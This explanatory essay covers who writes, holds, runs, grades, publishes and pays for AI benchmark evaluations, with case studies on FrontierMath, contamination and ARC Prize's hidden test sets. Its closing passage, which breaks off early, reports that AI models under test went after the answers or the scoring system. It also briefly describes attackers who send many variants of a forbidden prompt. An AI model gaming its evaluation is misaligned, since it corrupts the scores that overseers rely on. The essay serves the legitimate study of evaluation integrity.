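# Who runs, who grades and who holds the test set in AI evaluation

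## What jobs make up an AI evaluation, and who does each?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves, and produces a score or a written finding. Developers publish scores when they release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments have begun to use them to judge whether a model is dangerous. Most evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that different models can be tested on the same questions.

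People in the field usually call an evaluation first-party if the developer tests its own model, and third-party if an organisation that did not build the model tests it. These labels are useful, but they don't show who did each part of the work, and how far to trust a score depends on that. For example, a developer may run a test that university researchers wrote, and an outside evaluator may run its own test on the developer's computers, with the developer's money, under an agreement about what it can publish.

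### One task, from author to score

In 2025 Kenya's AI safety institute wrote ten tasks about fraud, including phishing and impersonation, for a joint exercise with other national institutes. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in enough detail to follow one of those tasks from start to finish.

The Kenyan authors wrote the task and the tools a model would need for it, which were small programs that imitate a real service without doing anything in the world. The task then became part of a test set, the questions and answers used to score a model. This set had 156 tasks per language, and the institutes translated it from English into eight other languages. Most of the remaining tasks came from public datasets, so they may already have been in the tested models' training data. This problem is called contamination,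 and it can raise a model's score without raising its ability. The risk was lower for the Kenyan tasks because they were new.

Singapore's institute ran the test on two models. The software around a model during a test is called its harness. It supplies the prompts, tools and memory, and sets limits on time or spending. The institute kept its harness simple, giving each model a choice of tools and telling it to think step by step and to plan before using one. A team that wanted to know the most a model could achieve would have worked harder on the harness. Effort spent on getting a model's best performance on a test is called elicitation.

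A grader is the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as correct. In this evaluation, two other AI models judged the full record of what the tested model had done, and human annotators labelled the same record on a sheet that left out the AI verdicts. Where a task asked for something malicious, the model passed only if it refused outright, so it failed even if it left a fraud half finished. The human labels determined the pass rate. With 156 tasks, one verdict moves the score by about two-thirds of a percentage point. The larger model passed between roughly 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The institutes replaced the models' names with letters when they published these figures.

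### Six jobs, and how each can spoil a score

The jobs behind that task were writing it, holding it, running the models, grading, publishing and paying, which presumably fell to the taxpayers of the countries involved. Each job gives its holder a different way to distort the result, by accident or on purpose.

Bad questions produce bad scores even when the people who run and grade the test are honest. SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the repair. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and 500 were kept. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and still found tests that were too narrow or too wide. A narrow test can reject a correct repair. A question writer with a stake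 in the outcome can also skew the scores deliberately, by picking tasks that a favoured model already does well. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, give this as one reason why AI companies have a conflict of interest whenever they write tests of their own products.

Custody is control over who can see and copy the test set. A careless custodian lets the questions leak onto the web, where they end up in training data, and a dishonest one can train on them directly. The usual defence is a held-out set, meaning test questions kept from a named party, normally the developer. Without one, a rising score alone can't show whether models have become more capable or have seen the questions in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the pass rate of leading models on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench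 Verified, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that rise is probably real, since coding models improved very quickly over this period, but anyone could have trained on those tasks.

Running the model involves choices that can change its score, and the first joint exercise by the national institutes is good evidence of this. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same public tests to the same model, Meta's Llama-3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports the results. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the American team got 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporean 89.9%. The three teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could produce before being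 cut off. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, gave a wider spread of scores, with no bug involved. Out of 100, the model scored 73.3 in the British team's run, 77.5 in the Singaporean team's and 82.7 in the American team's. The American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time improving its instructions. All three scores are valid, but they measure slightly different things. A developer who wants a dangerous ability to look small can therefore get a low score by putting little effort into the test.

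The runner can also try too hard, by adjusting the prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the institutes' network, renamed in late 2025), warns against this and suggests setting aside 20–30% of the items for the final run and tuning on the rest. Settings don't always matter this much, though. Seah and colleagues report that in the cybersecurity half of the exercise with the Kenyan tasks, neither changing the prompt nor removing a single tool significantly affected success rates. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's output more random, worsened the performance of one of the two models but didn't affect the other.

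Grading can fail in similar ways. In the fraud and data-leakage half, one AI judge disagreed with the human annotators on 15–36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23–41%. The judges mostly erred by being too lenient. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as benign. Anyone could make a model look safer by choosing a lenient judge and skipping the human check.

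Publishers mislead mostly by omission. They can leave out a bad run, the settings, or a whole part of the test. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) introduced Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Scale AI runs models on the public questions, has an OpenAI model grade the answers, and publishes the leaderboard. It also has a private held-out set, but its leaderboard page reports no scores on it. There may be a good reason for this, but it means readers can't check for a gap between public and private scores, which is one of the better signs of contamination. The models that the institutes tested in the joint exercise are anonymous, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

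The payer may never handle the test questions, but decides whether a test happens at all and whether the same evaluator gets the next contract. Thurnherr and colleagues note that an outside evaluator that depends on repeat business from AI companies has a reason to produce favourable assessments. They also think there is a fair case for making the companies pay most of the cost, since the companies gain the most from advanced models. But paying for an evaluation tends to bring influence over the other five jobs.

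In practice, the six jobs are hard to split cleanly among people who don't work together. Thurnherr and colleagues note that some elicitation methods have to be developed on the particular model being tested, so the people who write the evaluation need about as much access to the model as the people who run it. Interpreting a result can also require detailed knowledge of how the test was built.

### The common arrangements

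Six ways of dividing the work produce most of the scores that the public sees. In the simplest, the developer runs a public benchmark itself. In another, the test's creator keeps the questions hidden and sends them to a model on the developer's servers, as the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles do with some models. Because the developer's servers receive the questions, creators often ask for zero data retention, a promise by the developer not to store them. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type whatever they like instead of using fixed questions, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Independent evaluators such as the non-profit METR test some models before release. An evaluator may also be embedded, working inside the developer with access like an employee's.

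Government institutes can have developers send in their models instead of sending the test to the developers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched such a programme in summer 2026, with first tasks in quantum devices, genomics and video. According to NIST's *FAQs*, developers volunteer their models, and the institute runs them on unseen data in a sealed environment and posts the results publicly. Another option is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents the machine's operator cannot read. It can produce an attestation, a signed report that shows which software it is running, so that neither the developer nor the test holder has to reveal its secrets to the other.

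| Arrangement | Writes the test | Holds it | Runs the model | Grades | Publishes | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test, run by the developer | Academics, companies or non-profits | Everyone | Developer | Developer, by the benchmark's scoring rule | Developer | Developer |
| Hidden test, run over the developer's servers | Test creator | Test creator, though the developer's servers receive the questions | Test creator sends the questions; developer's servers compute the answers | Test creator | Test creator, often the developer too | Creator's funders, sometimes the developer |
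| Leaderboard of public votes | Visitors, as they type | Nobody in advance; the operator keeps the records | Operator, usually over developers' servers | Visitors | Operator | Operator's backers |
| Independent evaluator with pre-release access | Evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator, on access the developer grants | Evaluator | Evaluator or developer, on agreed terms | Donors, governments or the developer |
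| Government institute | Institute and partners | Institute | Institute | Institute | Institute, if it publishes at all | Taxpayers |
| Secure enclave | Test creator | Test creator, with a locked copy in the enclave | Software in the enclave | Software in the enclave | Either side, with an attestation | Either side or a third party |

These are typical cases, and many real ones fit two rows. For instance, an independent institute wrote the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and a developer paid for it.

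Every row has some drawback for the reader. In the first, the developer does nearly every job, but anyone else can download the same test and check the result once the model is available. In most of the other rows, the developer does fewer jobs, but the result is harder for everyone else to check because outside critics can't see a hidden test either.

### Who decides and who controls the machines

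A list of who does each job may not show who controls the evaluation. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, distinguish two kinds of power over an evaluation. Design authority is the power to decide what the evaluation tests and how. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on, including the terms on which others can use them. Design authority has two levels. An organisation with framework authority sets the rules, such as what counts as harm, which automated graders to use and how to analyse the results. An organisation with content authority contributes tasks, data or languages within rules that someone else has set.

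Of the six jobs, design authority covers writing the test and setting the grading rules, and infrastructure authority covers most of holding, running and paying. Infrastructure authority depends on whether a supplier can withdraw its support. Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but they give only partial credit for free computing from a cloud company, because the company can withdraw it. This is a bit generous to grants, since a funder can decline to renew them.

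Adan and colleagues applied the scheme to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. In three of the projects, African researchers designed the benchmark but depended on outsiders for the infrastructure, and the scheme rated the independence of all three as partial. Only two projects were rated "high": a Ugandan study of speech recognition that ran on a foundation grant, and a South African study of sentiment in tweets that used university hardware and some paid cloud services. As Adan and colleagues acknowledge, infrastructure and independence are linked partly by definition, because their idea of independence includes being able to run and repeat a test. The more informative finding is that no project was rated above partial for control of the design alone. Lack of hardware wasn't always the obstacle. One study took ultrasound scans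 from hospitals in five African countries and did all the analysis in Spain, on a single consumer-grade graphics card.

Twelve projects found through public documents are not a representative sample, and two of them ran no models. Poverty alone might also explain the pattern. To test that explanation, Adan and colleagues looked at the institutes' network, whose ten members are mostly from rich countries, and coded each member's role in the network's three published joint exercises.

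The second exercise, in early 2025, tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages and wrote the guide for human annotators, while other institutes, including Kenya's, annotated the answers in their own languages. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote the ten tasks on fraud, and Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises.

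The coding yields 29 records, one per institute per exercise (the United States did not take part in the third). Seven are blank because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders. In eight of the remaining 22, the institute led all or part of the exercise, and in all eight it also ran models. In the other 14, the institute did not lead, and it ran models in only five: Australia twice, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office once each. Canada, like Kenya, has no documented runs, so national income can't be the whole explanation.

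We don't know whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models or were happy to specialise. Official reports also tend to describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's, so other participants may have done work that wasn't recorded. Adan and colleagues acknowledge this and plan interviews to find out. They propose that each participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

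The first half of that remedy would also help catch faulty test runs, a benefit that has little to do with fairness between countries. Singapore's 89.9% on the word problems was found to be an error because two other institutes had run the same test on the same model. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia ran their own checks in Japanese and Mandarin Chinese. Nobody reported a second run in Kiswahili, so the published results for that language come from one run by one institute. Kenya's annotators could spot a bad answer in the transcripts, but they would have needed access to the models to catch a fault in the run itself.

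## What happens when a developer pays for the test and owns the answers?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, almost all of them unpublished. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, wrote it with more than 60 mathematicians and runs models on it. OpenAI paid for it, owns the 300 problems at its core and has the answers to most of them. No other AI company has a copy. OpenAI's models have set several records on FrontierMath, so readers have an obvious reason to ask what the company did with its copy.

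Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places the first three of its four tiers of problems between undergraduate work and what an advanced graduate student might explore, and the fourth at research level. A typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model can run code while it works, and then submits a short program that returns its answer, often a single whole number. Only that answer counts towards the score, which makes grading easy, but a model that had memorised a few hundred answers could get full marks without doing any mathematics.

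### From the first paper to the dispute

Epoch announced FrontierMath on 7 November 2024, in a paper that didn't mention OpenAI. At the time no model could solve more than about 2% of the problems. On 20 December Epoch posted a new version of the paper, which thanked OpenAI in one sentence for its "support in creating the benchmark". Later that day OpenAI announced o3 and reported a score of 25.2%. Epoch had asked for permission to disclose OpenAI's role before the November announcement, but OpenAI didn't give it until o3 was about to come out.

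The new sentence left out who owned the problems and who could see the answers. In mid-January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. By 21 January Fortune (2025) was describing "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, had admitted that OpenAI had many of the problems and solutions. By 24 January Epoch had published a fuller account of the terms.

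### The terms

OpenAI commissioned 300 FrontierMath problems and owns them, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to a held-out set. Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it can't share the problems or answers with anyone else unless OpenAI agrees in writing. Nat Friedman, a technology investor, had paid for an earlier pilot.

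The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. It did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, so Epoch was partly responsible for leaving them uninformed. In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote that Epoch had told only the contributors who explicitly asked.

OpenAI's verbal promise, as Besiroglu described it, ruled out training on the material, but it's unclear whether it ruled out other uses. A developer can benefit a lot from a good test without training on it, by running it on small experimental models or half-finished versions of a large one and keeping the changes that raise the score. An outside tester who reports one score per finished model gives the developer far less information to work with.

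The January statements about the held-out set were confusing. Besiroglu's first reply read as though the set already existed, but Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote at about the same time that his team was still developing it, and the official account said Epoch was "finalizing" 50 problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, OpenAI got its o3 result on a 180-problem version dated 26 November 2024, while the full set of 300 problems (290 private, 10 public) is dated 28 February 2025. Epoch therefore finished the held-out set after 24 January and probably by the end of February. When OpenAI announced its 25.2%, there was no held-out score to compare it with.

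OpenAI has all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The finished holdout set consists of the other 53 problems, for which OpenAI has the questions but not the solutions.

### The complaint and the replies

The contributors had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them to keep the problems out of email and shared online editors to prevent leaks. According to the LessWrong post, most of them believed that only Epoch would use their work. Critics on the forum argued that some would have refused to take part, or asked for more money, if they had known the client was OpenAI. Others said that mathematicians worried about AI risk had probably thought they were building a test that would warn of dangerous progress, and had instead given a developer something to optimize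 for. One contributor doubted that even a written promise not to train on the problems would help much, since no outsider could check whether OpenAI had kept it.

Epoch conceded most of this. Besiroglu wrote that Epoch should have insisted, as a condition of the deal, on being open with the mathematicians. Epoch also argued that a benchmark of this size is expensive to build, that it had approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, and that it remained free to publish whatever scores it found. Glazer thought the o3 score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model itself.

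Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3. McAleese said OpenAI downloaded the problems for testing long after it had finalized the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the version to announce. The dates make this fairly plausible. Contributors seem to have started writing problems in about September 2024, and when OpenAI announced o3's score, the version of FrontierMath it had used was less than four weeks old. But the denial covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has had most of the answers throughout the development of its later models.

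The economist Paul Romer was much less trusting in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that Glazer's view of the incentives comes from academic science, where a researcher caught lying loses their career. In a market where the winner takes everything, he argued, a lie only has to last until the firm is too far ahead to catch. He also called a held-out set an illusion if OpenAI can read the questions, because it could pay other mathematicians to solve them or pay the people who wrote them for the solutions.

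The second argument is correct but incomplete. At several hours to several days each, solving the 53 problems might take a few months of expert time, which OpenAI could easily afford. But someone would have to organise this deliberately, and several people would know about it. Withholding the solutions still protects against the more ordinary failure, in which the answers end up in the training data through an accident or one team's carelessness.

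Romer also predicted, wrongly, that OpenAI would never let Epoch independently assess o3. Epoch published its own o3 score on 18 April 2025, and it was lower than OpenAI's, as Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3*, so the clause that left Epoch free to publish seems to have worked.

### What 53 problems can reveal

If a model scores much higher on the 237 problems than on the 53 held-out ones, contamination may be the cause. The fewer problems there are, the larger the gap must be to suggest contamination.

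Suppose a model can solve 25% of problems of this kind. On 53 problems it would get about 13 right on average, but the number would vary with which problems were in the set. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, which for a score p on n problems is √(p(1 − p)/n). Here it is √(0.25 × 0.75/53), or about 6 percentage points. For the other 237 problems it is just under 3 points. The standard error of the gap between the two scores is √(5.9² + 2.8²), or about 6.6 points. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time, so this gap would have to reach 1.96 standard errors, or about 13 points.

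A real effect of 13 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. The true gap would have to be nearly 20 points for an 80% chance of detection. If leaked answers raised a model's score by 12 points on the 237 problems and did nothing for the other 53, its overall score would rise from 25% to about 35%, and the comparison would more likely than not miss the effect.

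Adding problems to OpenAI's part would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 53 held-out problems. Even if OpenAI's part were unlimited, the gap would have to reach nearly 12 points. Splitting the 290 problems evenly would lower the threshold to about 10 points, but OpenAI would then get the answers to far fewer of the problems it had paid for. A held-out set of this size can expose wholesale memorisation, such as a model that scores 90% on one part and 25% on the other, but it can't rule out a moderate boost.

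This comparison would probably also miss one use of the data, however large the held-out set was. If OpenAI had used the 237 problems to choose between training methods, and the chosen methods made its models better at mathematics in general, scores would rise on both those problems and the held-out set. The final score would still mostly reflect the models' real ability, but OpenAI would have had a research tool that its competitors lacked. This was a large part of what the critics objected to, and the only evidence on whether it happened is OpenAI's own word.

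### The scores on the two parts

Epoch has published several comparisons for OpenAI's models. Most are for Tier 4, which Epoch added in mid-2025. OpenAI was again the only company given access, but on stricter terms. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch withholds both the questions and the solutions for the other 20. Anyone who wanted to pay mathematicians to solve the held-out problems in advance would therefore have to obtain the questions first.

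The table's first two rows come from that post and from Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the last two come from the GPT-5.4 announcement. GPT-5 Pro's figures count every problem it solved in at least one of two runs.

| Model | Tier | Problems whose answers OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
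| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

Only the last row shows a gap in the direction that contamination would produce. Epoch AI reports that the gap isn't statistically significant. At scores near 50%, it would need to be about 15 points to be significant, and it is 10. But the result is compatible with anything from no contamination to quite a lot, because a 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 points in favour of the held-out problems to about 25 points in favour of the others.

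The Tier 4 results lean the other way. After the GPT-5.2 Pro run Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is true, since a model that had memorised OpenAI's copy should do worse on the held-out problems. What's odd is how much better the models do on them. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this unlikely. It comes to about 3% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 7% for GPT-5.4 Pro. (These aren't two independent pieces of evidence, since both models faced the same 48 problems.)

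Apart from luck, the most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems are easier. If so, the comparison is less informative than it looks, because the difference in difficulty could mask a boost from leaked answers on the 28 harder problems. Difficulty may also differ between the two sets in Tiers 1–3, though the direction is unknown. OpenAI already had many solutions before Epoch finished the held-out set, so Epoch presumably had to build that set largely from newer problems, which could be harder or easier than the older ones.

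Google and xAI never had access to the private problems, so any gap between their models' scores on the two parts should reflect difficulty and chance. Subtracting that gap from the one for OpenAI's models would give a much better estimate of how much access raises scores. It would also remove some of the noise, since every model faces the same problems. Epoch has tested Google's and xAI's models on Tier 4, so it should already have the data for a first attempt.

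### The arrangement now

In June 2026 Epoch released a revised version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It removed twelve problems, leaving 285 private ones in Tiers 1–3 and 41 in Tier 4, so the number each side holds has changed slightly since the comparisons above. Epoch's results page now discloses OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and exclusive access to part of it, and links to a conflict-of-interest statement. In November 2024 the paper mentioned neither the funding nor the access.

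Epoch has also published a more general conflict-of-interest statement in *Our Funding*, an older version of its page on donors. It acknowledges funding from and contracts with large AI companies and governments, and says it invests part of its money in semiconductor and AI stocks. It commits to impartial research but describes no mechanism to enforce that commitment. The current version of the page, *Support Us*, is more specific about individual deals. Epoch promises there to disclose any industry sponsorship or data access agreement, and lists full editorial independence among the things it considers before taking on a partner.

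OpenAI paid for writing the problems, but Epoch AI says philanthropic grants and donations mainly fund its benchmarking. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which gave $600,000 for computing in July 2026 and $22.7 million in general support that October.

In 2025 xAI paid Epoch to evaluate its Grok 4 model and supplied computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and kept the right to publish its findings. It reported a score of 2% on FrontierMath's Tier 4 and noted that connection errors had affected 8 of the 48 problems. Epoch also lists Google DeepMind as a partner for model evaluations in 2025 and for a 2026 FrontierMath test of DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician". OpenAI is still a partner, listed in 2026 for an audit of FrontierMath's data and for work on a program to check answers to unsolved problems.

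Outsiders can check very little of this. Epoch publishes its testing code, but for FrontierMath it publishes records of what a model did on only a handful of public problems. For the private problems, readers have to rely on the scores Epoch reports, and rival developers can't inspect those problems without OpenAI's permission.

Sevilla conceded in 2025 that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath scores. For future benchmarks, Epoch AI promised to keep ownership, name the funders at release, and give all AI companies equal access, either by publishing the test or by charging any company a fee for controlled access.

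In September 2026, Epoch AI introduced a public benchmark of 68 unsolved mathematics problems. Nobody had a solution to any of them as of August, so there was no answer key for a funder to own. This protection is temporary because, as Epoch acknowledges, people will publish solutions, which will eventually reach training data. Epoch can then drop the problems solved before a model's training cutoff and compare all models on the rest.

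## Can a hidden test stay hidden?

OpenAI received its copy of FrontierMath under a contract. Most creators of hidden tests don't give developers a copy, but they still have to ask the model the questions, and the best-known models run only on computers that their developers control or rent. Each test run therefore sends the questions to the company the creator most wants to keep them from. How much this matters depends on how much a leak would raise the score.

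### What a leak does to a score

The effect is hard to measure on a commercial model, because outsiders can't see its training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch, with a known number of copies of a test mixed into the training text. The test was MATH, a public set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They used five model sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and between zero and 3,162 copies of the test. The trained models then wrote out solutions to the same problems, and a program checked the final answers.

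Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test did about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose to the maximum. Schaeffer and colleagues then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, and separately changed the numbers while keeping the wording. Either change cut every model's score to almost zero, because the models had memorised the text and learned no usable mathematics from it.

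The figure of 100 copies almost certainly doesn't apply to commercial models, which are much larger. MATH contains about 1.4 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 100 copies made up about 2% of the largest model's training data. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, they would make up about one part in 70,000. The larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests a commercial model could need a smaller share. But extra training on fresh text eroded this advantage, and the larger models lost it more easily.

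Schaeffer and colleagues also used a finer measure: how well each model predicted the reference solutions, token by token. They fitted curves to estimate the best that clean training could achieve, even with unlimited computing. Almost every model beat that limit after training on just one copy of the test. I would not rely too heavily on this result.

 It depends on extending curves from five small models out to infinity, and actual test scores didn't move at that dose.

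Longer solutions were also harder to reproduce from memory, especially at a high temperature, because a model has to get every token right. For the largest model with 316 copies in its training text, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400. Many hidden tests, including FrontierMath, require only a short answer, which is probably the easiest kind to memorise.

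### ARC Prize's three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation is a non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. In versions 1 and 2, a model works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new grid. Version 3 consists of interactive games.

ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets. Anyone can download the public set. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set to test commercial models through an API, which means sending the tasks to the developer's servers. Only a few trusted parties can see the private set, which is used to rank entries in a competition on Kaggle, a data-science contest platform.

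An ordinary server needs the questions in readable form to compute an answer, so encrypting them on their way to the developer doesn't stop the developer from reading them. The developer could then keep the questions and its model's answers, though not the answer key. The missing key is a real obstacle for FrontierMath's held-out problems, but a much smaller one for ARC-AGI. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), at least two members of the public with no special training solved each task in version 2. Anyone who kept the questions could pay people to write a key.

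To keep its test tasks from leaking, ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every provider it tests, although it can't inspect their servers to check. It also turns off web search, which could spread the tasks online, and limits how many models it tests. It acknowledges that some tasks may still leak over time, which is why it calls the set semi-private.

Releasing new versions of a test limits the damage from a leak. ARC Prize releases one roughly every year, so that the most closely watched scores come from tasks with less exposure. This takes a lot of work and makes long-run comparisons harder, because a score on version 3 means something different from the same score on version 1.

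The safest arrangement is to run the model where the test is kept. In the Kaggle competition, entrants submit code that runs on the private tasks without an internet connection, so the tasks never reach a developer's server. *ARC Prize 2025* describes this set as "theoretically free from leakage". But entrants have to hand over a complete system, and the leading developers don't do that with their best models, so the set can't test the models that most readers want to know about.

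ARC Prize also verifies a few open-source systems outside the competition. Its staff first read the code to check that it doesn't log the tasks. They then open the Kaggle notebook, swap in the semi-private set and run the notebook for up to 12 hours. These systems may call commercial models over the internet, and those calls again expose the tasks to the companies that run the models.

### What the gap between two sets can miss

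Before accepting a score from one of these open-source systems, ARC Prize compares the system's results on the public and semi-private sets. The two scores must be within 10 percentage points of each other on version 1, within 3 on version 2 and within 15 on version 3. The limits differ because the public tasks are easier than the semi-private ones in version 1, about equally hard in version 2 and harder in version 3.

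This check is good at catching a system tuned to the public tasks, since it would score well on those and poorly on the hidden ones, but it is poor at detecting a leak of the hidden tasks. On version 1, a leak would raise the semi-private score towards the public one, so the system would pass more easily.

ARC Prize also tracks the gap over time and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set has been exposed. That makes sense for version 1, but on version 3 the semi-private score should already be the higher of the two, so a leak would widen the gap. If the difference without a leak were 5 points, a leak could add almost 10 more without exceeding the 15-point limit.

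Very high scores make the comparison nearly useless. ARC Prize's *Results* lists ten entries from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that scored exactly 98.5% on version 1, all dated between June and November 2026. A model with that score would have to score below 88.5% on the easier public tasks to show a gap of more than 10 points.

The limit for version 2 has the opposite weakness, because it could reject honest work. Suppose each set had 100 tasks and a system could solve half of all tasks of this kind. The standard error of the gap would be √(2 × 0.25/100), or about 7 points, so chance alone would put the two scores more than 3 points apart over half the time. Matching the two sets carefully would reduce the problem, but a 3-point limit would be safe only if the matching removed most of the random variation.

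A developer can also train a model on the test's format without seeing any hidden task. In July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on version 3, about two weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored 7.8%. The Decoder noted that Anthropic had developed Opus 5 after the format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles. There is no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the actual tasks. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games made by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 did no better than a statistical tie with two other models, including Anthropic's own Fable 5. Training on similar puzzles would raise scores on the public and semi-private sets together, so the gap between them wouldn't reveal it. ARC Prize can't hide the format as well as the tasks, because researchers need published examples to work on the problem.

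### The dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026 zero data retention, one of ARC Prize's defences, became unavailable for a leading model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a rule that it would keep all prompts and outputs for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero data retention. The rule also covered Mythos 5, a related but more restricted model, and any later models that Anthropic judged similarly capable.

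Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that it stores conversations for safety, because some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work, and each looks harmless alone. Under the policy, staff can't read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in limited circumstances, such as after an automated system flags something, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires a copy.

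ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on these terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the foundation said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. So a measure meant to prevent misuse also blocked an independent test.

The added risk to the questions was probably small. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without permission, and nobody has suggested that it planned to train on ARC-AGI. Zero retention also requires ARC Prize to trust the developer, but if the developer keeps its promise not to retain the data, no copy remains that could later be stolen, leaked by a careless employee or obtained by court order. An exception for Anthropic would also have made it hard for ARC Prize to refuse one to Google or OpenAI.

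ARC Prize continued to test other Anthropic models. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports semi-private scores for that model on 24 July, and Anthropic's policy doesn't list Opus 5 among the models it covers.

Anthropic relaxed the rule in September, mainly because of its business customers. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that companies in finance, healthcare and law had been unable to use the models with sensitive data, and that Microsoft had restricted internal use. After talking to more than 100 business customers, Anthropic announced a system that would keep the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else, and Anthropic notifies the organisations that qualify for the exception.

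ARC Prize now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on version 1 and 89.2% on version 2, with no score on version 3. It doesn't give the date of the run or the retention terms. The September change is the most likely explanation for the new scores, but the two organisations may have reached a private agreement earlier. Either way, ARC Prize was lucky that banks and hospitals wanted the same thing, because a small non-profit would have had much less power to change the policy alone.

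Zero data retention also covers less than the name suggests. Willing advises customers to ask whether it applies to logs, metadata and safety signals as well as to prompts and answers. The records that matter most to a test creator are those that contain the text of a question, such as an error log.

### Models that look for the answers

People at a developer can compromise a hidden test, and so can careless handling of data. Two cases in 2026 showed that the model taking the test can also target the answers or the scoring system.

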